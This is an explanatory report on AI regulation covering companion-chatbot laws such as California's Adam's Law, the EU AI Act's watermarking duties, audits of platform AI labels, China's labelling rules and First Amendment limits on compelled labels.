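Character.AI announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which an investment fund had formed the month before, had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. The buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories so that those users can keep using the service. The bankruptcy court had scheduled a hearing on both deals for December 7 and 8, and the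 company expected to close them around December 31.

Excluding minors' data met part of the states' objection. The attorneys general did not have to prove injury, and they could act before the data changed hands because the sale needed a judge's approval. Few other disputes over companion chatbots have given public authorities such a convenient time to intervene. The buyer has also promised to maintain high safety and privacy standards. This is only an assurance, but SB 243 and New York's law will apply to whoever operates the platform.

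People with claims against the old company are in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits, and claimants then share the company's remaining assets with other creditors. The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash, less than half of the $100 million in the example above.

### Do reminders help attached users?

The three-hour reminder is based on the assumption that people are safer if they remember they are talking to software. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed that assumption in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their argument.

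People in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion is not human, but they become attached anyway. Knowing this may even contribute to the attachment. Many users confide in a chatbot because software will not judge or gossip about them, and confiding in someone tends to increase closeness. Reminding a lonely person that their only source of support is not human could therefore make them lonelier. In the most extreme cases, researchers warn, the reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wishes to join the chatbot in its own reality.

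Other research also suggests that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is artificial. Participants in *Digital Companionship* (2025) said they automatically treated ChatGPT as a person even though they knew it was AI, and *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users considered their conversations emotionally significant even though they knew they were talking to AI. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in 4,432 posts by Character.AI users, about a fifth of all the posts it analysed and 53% of those that described an emotional outcome. Some users also wrote that they found it painful that the chatbot was artificial.

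The evidence that reminders cause harm is much weaker. These studies used interviews and posts, and people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users. Testing the effect of reminders would require a trial that gives them to some users and not to others, then compares how the two groups fare. The opinion paper does not report such a trial. Laestadius calls finding the best way to remind people "a critical research priority".

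There is a case for keeping the reminders, though, since they may help a minority of users who really are confused, especially when a character insists that it is human. California's version also tells minors to take a break, which could help even those who were never confused. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can help in some contexts. They mainly object to sending them without regard to what the user is going through, which is how reminders on a timer work.

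Making honesty part of the conversation may be a better approach. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends warm responses that are still honest that the chatbot is not human. It also advises developers to ensure the chatbot never expresses jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. The advice on honesty fits the experiments on error warnings, which favoured warnings tied to a particular answer.

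This dispute could also affect lawsuits. A plaintiff who sues over a missing reminder must show that its absence caused an injury, and the operator can cite researchers who doubt the reminder would have helped.

### Adam's Law

California has already gone beyond the three-hour reminder with SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

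The law requires an operator to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, which removes the incentive not to know a user's age. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must, from July 2027, set limits that only a parent can change. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, the chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation into the next, and push notifications are off.

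Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must do the same to stop it from simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. Operators must still periodically tell the child that they are talking to AI, but the law doesn't set an interval. A company can no longer comply by displaying this notice while letting the chatbot contradict it.

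Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until July 1. For the six months in between, neither statute appears to require reminders for minors or limits on sexual content, although the suicide protocol stays in force.

Enforcement also changes. The last row of the table assumes a year-long breach that affects 100,000 users, with one violation per user under SB 243.

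| | SB 243 | New York | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Injured users | Attorney general | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents |
| Proof of injury | Yes | No | Only in private suits |
| Amount | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per day | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits |
| Example | $100m if every user proves injury | About $5.5m | Up to $500m in penalties if negligent |

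Adam's Law makes private suits harder than SB 243 did. A child must have suffered actual harm, emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum for damages. Prosecutors can seek penalties that grow with the number of children affected, and they do not have to prove what happened to each child. But they still need to find the breach, and companies hold much of the evidence about how their chatbots treat children.

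The law therefore brings back the independent audits that the legislature dropped from SB 243. Operators must have their first audit by January 2029 and send a summary to the attorney general, who can obtain the full report for cause. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and a platform that just sold for about $32 million is very unlikely to reach that threshold.

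## Machine-readable marks under Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI companies to put a machine-readable mark in the content their systems generate, because an image or a paragraph can reach people who never used the program that made it and so never saw its warnings.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its visible or audible content. Under the C2PA standard, a program that creates or edits an image can record its own name, the time and the changes it made. It then computes a short code from the image, adds the code to the record and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has since altered the record or the image.

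A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the record was accurate. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that ordinary signing software cannot check whether the pixels it receives came from a camera's sensor, so a forger who feeds it a fake video can get a genuine signature. Even an accurate record covers only how the file was made. The event in the picture and the caption still need independent confirmation, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes. For example, a photograph of a flood can have valid credentials but a caption that names the wrong town.

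The signature also does not keep the record attached to the file. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), users can easily remove the metadata before posting the file.

### Watermarks and false alarms

A watermark is part of the content, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to lose. A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word from several plausible candidates. In one simple watermark design, a secret key selects half the vocabulary at each step, and the model slightly favours words from that half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can identify the watermark by counting the favoured words.

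A writer who knows nothing about the key will land on favoured words about half the time. The detector measures how far a passage departs from that:

z = (favoured words − half of all words) / (½ × √all words)

An unmarked passage of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.2, which is strong evidence of a watermark because fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high. A 30-word passage with 19 favoured words has almost the same share, but its z is only 1.5, and about one in ten unmarked passages of that length would score as high.

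Predictable text is hard to watermark, as is short text. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which the model has one sensible choice and the key has no effect. Sums, short factual answers and much computer code therefore carry little or no watermark.

Whoever runs the detector must also decide how high a score must be for a text to be flagged. If universities check a million 200-word essays, all written by students without AI, and accept a false-positive rate of 1%, they will wrongly flag 10,000. Raising the threshold to 4.2 would cut that to fewer than 20, but the detector would then miss more passages that carry the mark.

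Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, measured this trade-off for SynthID-Text, the text version of Google's watermark, on two openly available models. With the false-positive rate at 1%, their detector caught 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. It did little better than chance on code. If 100,000 out of a million 200-token passages carried the mark, the detector would correctly flag 39,000 and wrongly flag 9,000, so almost one flag in five would be wrong. Companies' own detectors may be better than the basic one used in the study, but the researchers found no company that had published its error rates.

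### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 divides obligations between providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, which use those systems professionally.

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on generated audio, images, video and text | Provider | Help with standard editing; output that does not substantially change the user's input; certain lawful police uses | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the EU market |
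| A clear label on deepfakes | Deployer | Certain lawful police uses; a less intrusive label for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works | August 2, 2026 |
| A clear label on AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Deployer | Certain lawful police uses; text that has had human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility | August 2, 2026 |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued final guidelines on these duties on July 20, 2026. Reed Smith reports that they exempt translations, source code and short outputs from marking. The definition of a deepfake is broad. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can qualify, and an advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it is does qualify. An AI-generated background behind an accurately shown product does not. Deployers do not have to label deepfakes from before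 August 2, but they must label text that a model wrote earlier if they publish it after that date.

The exception for edited text covers a lot of journalism. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. An inspector may struggle to tell whether the editor read the article, because the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content does not call for publishers to document individual reviews.

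Providers' marks must work well, survive ordinary handling and be compatible with other companies' systems, but only as far as is "technically feasible" given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty clearly requires a mark but leaves the standard it must meet vague. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) consider plain text particularly hard to regulate. No text watermark can withstand a determined attacker who adapts to it, ordinary editing weakens the evidence, and unmarked human writing can resemble machine output. When a detector misses a passage, the provider can often blame the limits of the technology, and an authority would need detailed test results to disprove that explanation.

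The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with €20 million in turnover could be fined at most €600,000.

### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives instructions for meeting these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on June 10, 2026.

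Providers that sign must normally mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and passages under 200 tokens need no mark. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) equates 200 tokens to roughly 150 words and reports that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. Nemecek and colleagues' 39% detection rate is for 200-token passages, which suggests that a cautious detector will miss the watermark in many texts just above the threshold.

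Signatories must also offer a detector for every mark they use, generally free and open to the public if the public may see the content. They may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because weak results could mislead other people. By February 2, 2027, they must make their detectors work together. At present, someone with an unfamiliar image may have to try one company's detector after another. One solution in the code is a public signal in the file showing which detector to use.

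The code provides deployers with free icons that combine the letters "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified". In tests in several EU countries, users found icons with an explicit word easier to notice and understand. The icon must be visible without a click, for example in the top right corner of an image. Deepfake audio needs a short spoken notice or a similar signal.

The code requires providers to demonstrate "low error rates" but sets no maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may use internal tests to show this. Bringing in outside experts is optional. California's suicide protocol for companion chatbots also has no required success rate, although European authorities can at least ask signatories for their compliance documents and for access to their marking and detection systems.

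### What signing changes

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. On November 18 the European Commission counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Adobe, Midjourney and xAI, which all offer image generators, were not on the provider list.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but authorities will supervise signatories and non-signatories differently. For signatories, they intend to focus on whether the company follows the code. Non-signatories must show by other means that they comply with Article 50. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says these companies may have to compare their own measures with the code's and may receive more requests for information. According to Reed Smith,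 authorities can treat adherence to the code as a mitigating factor when they set a fine.

Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and authorities can still investigate a signatory. A company can withdraw its signature by letter. It then loses the benefits of signing but remains bound by Article 50 and liable to the same fines.

Google signed the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) warned that adding regulatory complexity while the technology is still developing could work against Europe's goals of competitiveness and simpler rules. Massin also feared that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to find the context they need. The concern about labels is reasonable for visible ones but hardly applies to marks that only software reads. Article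 50 requires visible labels only on deepfakes and some published text, and a common icon should make them less confusing.

Meta's decision to sign the transparency code was more surprising, because it had refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose models. According to PPC Land, the two decisions are consistent because the general-purpose code covers the models themselves, including their documentation and systemic risks, while the transparency code covers their output. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents the signature as a continuation of the labelling that Meta announced in February 2024.

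### Fifty image generators before the duty

Most image generators were doing much less. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used systems more than a year before Article 50 applied. Most came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and the rest from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They generated at least two images with each system, using the prompt "A PhD student" and a request for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the files for metadata and known watermarks and read each provider's documentation.

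Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark, but five of those did so only on some images. The study's abstract describes this 38% as "adequate", but according to its discussion, it is doubtful that most of the techniques were robust enough for the Act. Six systems relied on metadata alone. Only nine systems (18%) had a visible label, and users could remove it in five of them, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Only four systems (8%) always labelled the deepfake.

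Of the ten large developers that ran their own models, eight used machine-readable marks and two used visible labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that visible labels, unlike hidden marks, spoil the product for users. Marks tended to disappear when another company built an app on the same model. Article 50 applies to the finished system, so the maker of a small app is responsible even if the model's developer could have added a watermark far more easily.

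The researchers may have missed watermarks that providers neither disclosed nor made detectable, so the true share could have been higher. No repeat of the audit appears to have been published since August 2026. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a later, much narrower measurement. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark in 36 of 200 images (18%) from the GPT-Image-2 model that people had posted on X, and in none of 200 real photographs. The 18% figure does not show how well the watermark survives posting, because OpenAI was still introducing it and the first marked images in the sample date from April 25, 2026. It is encouraging that there were no false alarms, but 200 photographs are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate.

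### How Anthropic marks Claude's text

Text provides better evidence that the law changed what companies do. OpenAI built a text watermark for ChatGPT but decided against using it. Search Engine Journal reports that in a company survey, almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text. A company that marks its text when its rivals do not may lose customers to them. Article 50 removes much of that disadvantage by binding every provider in the EU market.

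Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, citing the AI Act. Users can't switch the watermark off. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe. Thousands of people joined the online arguments that followed, and Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of cancelled subscriptions.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text and works differently from the half-vocabulary design. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit a sentence, a language model ordinarily uses a random number to choose between them. Claude computes that number from the secret key and the preceding words. Neither word becomes more likely overall, but a detector with the key can check whether a long series of choices matches the key.

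Many users feared that the watermark would make Claude's writing or code worse. Nemecek and colleagues could not compare Claude with and without the watermark, so they tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two other models. It affected prose no more than rerunning the same model with different random numbers did. For code, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 63.8% to 60.7% on one model and did not fall on the other. These results make large losses in Claude's quality unlikely, but they don't show which settings Anthropic uses.

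The December deadline also seems to have led Anthropic to add text watermarks to two older models. On October 5, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) noted that Anthropic still listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 without them. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed both as supported. The watermark may still be unreliable in these and some other older models when a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words.

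A detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved. If Claude corrects the punctuation in a letter, its few changes will probably leave too little of the watermark to detect. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office whose own draft could pick up an AI signature after Claude tidies or translates it. A university that treated the watermark as proof of cheating could punish a student who wrote an essay in another language and had Claude translate it.

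Anthropic also states that the watermark cannot identify a user or organisation, but outsiders have to take this on trust. A company could give each customer a different key and later check whose key matched a text, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that no test of the output could reveal this practice. Verifying Anthropic's claim would require an audit of how it creates and assigns its keys. Article 50 does not require an independent audit, and no accredited body exists to carry one out.

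### Who can enforce the duty

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law, enforce Article 50. Where one company developed both the model and the system built on it, as with ChatGPT and Claude, the Commission's AI Office has similar powers. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the Act gives no right to damages to people misled by an unmarked image.

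As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced an enforcement action under Article 50. This is unsurprising, since systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks.

A missing mark on images should be one of the easier breaches to prove. Three researchers checked 50 systems with free accounts and a simple tool, and an inspector could generate and test hundreds of images from a single app. The company could hardly dispute the result, since the inspector would have made the images and could use the company's own detector. Regulators are therefore far more likely to detect a missing mark than a skipped safety test, which makes the €15 million maximum fine a serious threat.

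Text is harder to check because the key is secret and only the company can provide a detector. Anthropic currently offers its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations, while the public can check only files. An authority can measure how often the detector misses the watermark by submitting passages it has generated with Claude. To find out whether the company could feasibly do better, it would need to compare different companies' technical records, but the companies test against different internal benchmarks.

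The hardest part of enforcement against small apps may be collecting fines. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 3 of the 40 systems they took from search results and the App Store came from providers in EU countries. A large developer with European customers and offices has much more to lose than an app maker outside the EU that can close and reopen under another name.

### A mark that the viewer never sees

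Someone who receives a marked image in a group chat can't see the mark. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and argues that it fits poorly with Article 50(5), which requires the information to reach people clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. A detector can't do that for a person who has no reason to look for one. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) similarly interprets the marking duty as requiring both labels that people can understand and marks that machines can read.

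The requirement is narrower under the code. Providers comply by clearly presenting the detector's result to people who want to check where something came from. Deployers are responsible for visible labels, and the code only encourages providers to offer a button that adds one. This division makes some sense, because a provider cannot know whether a user will publish a picture as news or keep it as a joke, and labelling everything would produce the clutter that Google fears. But people who use deepfakes to deceive others are the least likely to label them, and someone who shares one privately may not count as a deployer.

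Visible marks are technically simple, at least for images. Meta puts one on the photorealistic images its AI generates, and Snapchat adds a small ghost icon, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). But anyone can crop these marks out, so they work best alongside a hidden mark that software can still find.

Social platforms could solve much of the problem by reading the hidden mark and showing a label to everyone. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, expects providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible. Article 50 doesn't require platforms to take part. Under the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer, and the code merely encourages platforms to preserve the metadata and help users add labels.

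## What happens to labels on social platforms

Article 50 does not require social platforms to show users the hidden marks in AI-generated content, but several of the largest platforms have promised to label such content. China has required its platforms to label it since September 2025, and California will begin requiring this in January 2027.

### Testing the platforms' promises

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes a test using a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video app. Reporters confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI as its source, then posted it to eight platforms on the default settings. Only YouTube labeled it, with the notice "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which people see only if they click through to it. All eight platforms stripped the signed data from the clip, so viewers could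 not have checked where it came from.

One clip cannot show how often a platform fails, and not every platform had broken a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, X had left the coalition behind the standard, and Snapchat appeared to have no ties to it. Google replied that adoption "will take time". LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond.

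Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond.

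In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that every platform except Instagram had improved. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) that the generators write their marks in different formats and each platform reads only some of them. This explains many of the remaining failures.

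| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Where it succeeded or failed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Labelled everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Labelled content from OpenAI and Meta, but not from Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI; missed Meta's images |
| TikTok | About 33% | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised some of Meta's images; apparently did not read Content Credentials |

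LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed almost everything from one of the three generators. LinkedIn ignores the older IPTC tag that Meta puts in its files. Google and OpenAI both use Content Credentials, but in different versions, and Pinterest reads only OpenAI's. Failures this regular are an engineering problem that a company can fix. IPTC recommends that generators write both the IPTC tag and Content Credentials.

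These were also easy cases, because the testers used well-known generators and did not try to hide anything. When platforms do show a label, the poster has often added it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites a study by Kuipers of videos that creators had tagged with an AI hashtag. Platform labels appeared on 52% of the YouTube Shorts and 38% of the TikTok videos, and creators had applied most of those labels.

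Few platforms punish creators for leaving the label off. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that most of those with disclosure rules respond to a breach only by adding the label themselves. Only two of the 40, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when the platform wrongly labelled their own work as AI.

Anyone with a few free accounts can detect a platform's failure to label content, and few of the promises AI companies make are so easy to check. But the platforms' promises were often too vague to breach. LinkedIn, for example, said it was "committed to fostering a trusted experience". The consequence of failing to label was an unflattering article. That publicity may have contributed to the improvement between the two audits, though the platforms were also preparing for new laws in California and elsewhere.

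### China's labelling measures

China's rules took effect on September 1, 2025. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that they require two labels on synthetic content. One is visible or audible, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. The other is hidden in the file's metadata, where it marks the content as AI-generated and identifies the service that made it. A service may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but it must first tell the user about the duty to label and then keep a record for at least six months.

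Platforms have to check the files that users upload. Under the rules summarised in Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content*, they sort AI content into three groups:

- **Confirmed:** the platform finds a hidden label in the file.
- **Possible:** there is no hidden label, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated.
- **Suspected:** there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI.

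The platform must show viewers a notice that matches the group and record the result in the file's metadata so the next platform can read it. Users must declare AI content when they post it. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so.

The "suspected" group makes this duty much broader than the American companies' promises. A Chinese platform is supposed to look for other evidence when a file arrives without a mark, so it cannot use the missing mark as an excuse. But detecting AI content without a mark is unreliable, so a platform that fears punishment has a reason to label too much.

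In February 2026 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In May it counted more than 520,000 short videos taken down and over 68,000 accounts penalised since January (Yicai Global, 2026). That month it also extended a pilot with 12 large companies to all platforms. MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) reports that creators must now choose a label before they can publish a short video.

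Most of these actions were against people who posted content. The clearest case against companies came on April 28, 2026, when the regulator announced that it had punished the video editor CapCut, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Dreamina. All three belong to ByteDance, which also owns Douyin, China's version of TikTok. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists regulatory inquiries, orders to fix the problem, warnings and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible, but mentions no fines. A warning still matters in China because the same regulator can have an app taken down. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a later campaign against all harmful AI content, not just missing labels, in which authorities removed or penalised 2,400 apps.

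The counts are poor evidence of compliance because they overlap in time and mix different offences. *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) reports penalties against 98,000 accounts, including accounts that failed to cite news sources or to mark staged scenes as fiction. The counts also don't include the number of items that should have had a label. Xinhua puts China's output of AI audio and video at more than 2 billion clips in 2025. Half a million removals could mean that nearly everyone else complied or that the regulator found very few of the violations.

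There is little independent evidence. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a review written for the newsletter ocpl about ten months after the rules began, found that unlabelled AI videos still circulated and that platforms had wrongly flagged human work as AI-generated. An upload test like Indicator's would allow a direct comparison, but nobody appears to have published one for Douyin or its rivals. China has made labelling a routine step in posting a video, but it is unknown whether a Chinese viewer is more likely than an American one to see a label on a given deepfake.

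### California's AI Transparency Act

California imposes a narrower duty. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) originally covered only companies that make AI generators. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the act's start to August 2, 2026 and added platforms, download sites and camera makers.

| Who | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI image, video and audio generators | Put a hidden mark in the content and offer a free tool that reads it | August 2, 2026 |
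| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Find standard origin data, show it clearly and not knowingly remove it | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the hidden mark | January 1, 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Add origin data by default on new devices, with a choice for the user | January 1, 2028 |

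The Act does not require marks on text. The generator's hidden mark must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must also be extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible.

The legislature rewrote much of this within two months of the start date. SB 1000 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) became law and took effect on September 30, 2026. It removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so small generators now have the same duties as large ones. It also ended the requirement to offer users a visible label. In its findings, the legislature says that contradictions between visible and hidden information damage trust. Creators who want to disclose their use of AI may therefore have no built-in way to do so, and the public depends even more on platforms to reveal the hidden mark.

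AB 2713, a second law passed the same day, revised the platforms' duties before they took effect. Under the text on CalMatters (2026), a platform must have an interface that reliably indicates whether a file's data identify it as AI-generated or as captured by a camera. It must also name the AI system or device and let users inspect the data, either on the platform or through a link. Stripping the data, as all eight platforms did with the Post's video, will be illegal if a platform does it knowingly and could feasibly avoid it.

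The duty covers only data that follow, or work with, a widely adopted standard. Content Credentials and the IPTC tag both appear to qualify, so LinkedIn and Instagram would find it hard to justify reading one and ignoring the other. But California's law, unlike China's, does not require platforms to look for AI content that arrives without a mark. A platform can therefore show an unlabelled deepfake without breaching its duty if the generator did not add the required data or the deepfake's maker removed them.

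The free checking tools are also at an early stage. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS evaluated them in August 2026, and Indicator wrote in the headline of *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* that "they need work".

Only public lawyers can sue under the Act, namely the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate one. A platform that showed no labels for a year would owe

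365 × $5,000 = $1.8 million.

In 2024 Meta took in about $5,200 in revenue every second, so a penalty of $5,000 a day would hardly affect its decisions. A breach would very likely be detected, since a city attorney's office could repeat Indicator's test in a few weeks, but even a small gain from the breach could exceed the fine. A court might instead count every unlabelled post as a violation. The penalty for 100,000 posts would then be $500 million, and the Act would be a serious constraint. The Act's text leaves both readings open. Prosecutors can probably also ask for a court order under the state's general Unfair Competition Law, and a company that defied one would face much more than $5,000 a day.

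### How far a state can compel a label

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled statements, a test that few laws pass. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

Businesses get less protection when they describe what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ingredient lists and many product warnings depend on this rule.

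The Court showed the limits of that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned notices that California required pregnancy centres to display. An unlicensed centre that put up a "Choose Life" billboard would have had to add a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. The Court held that this was too great a burden for a problem the state had not shown to be real.

California's election deepfake laws ran into the same difficulty. One of them, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly spreading deceptive AI content about candidates around an election, but it allowed parody that carried a label as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, whose parody advertisement imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued because a label of that size would have filled his screen. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in Sacramento blocked most of the law in October 2024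 and struck it down in August 2025. The judge applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less restrictive ways to address false election content, including answering it with more speech.

A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, which makes it closer to the platform duties that begin in January. The same judge also struck it down, but under Section 230, a federal statute that prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post.

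Laws that require companies to disclose information have had mixed results in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that these reports would make companies take positions on contested political questions, so they were not ordinary commercial disclosure. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the law but failed to show that it was likely to win.

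No court appears to have ruled on the AI Transparency Act itself. The generator's duty looks fairly safe, since the name of a system and the time it made a file are plain facts about the company's own product, and a hidden mark does not obscure anyone's message. The platform's duty is more vulnerable because it concerns other people's posts, and platforms will probably cite the ruling on AB 2655. California can answer that platforms only have to pass on data the file already contains, without judging whether a post is true or taking anything down. A small icon that opens those data would also be much easier to defend than a label that fills the screen.

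A duty like China's to label "suspected" AI content would be riskier in the United States, because a platform's guess about a user's video is not an uncontroversial fact. A wrong guess would attach a damaging statement to genuine footage.

### What labels do to readers

Researchers have found that labels are much better at helping people recognize that a machine made something than at changing what they believe about its subject.

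*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

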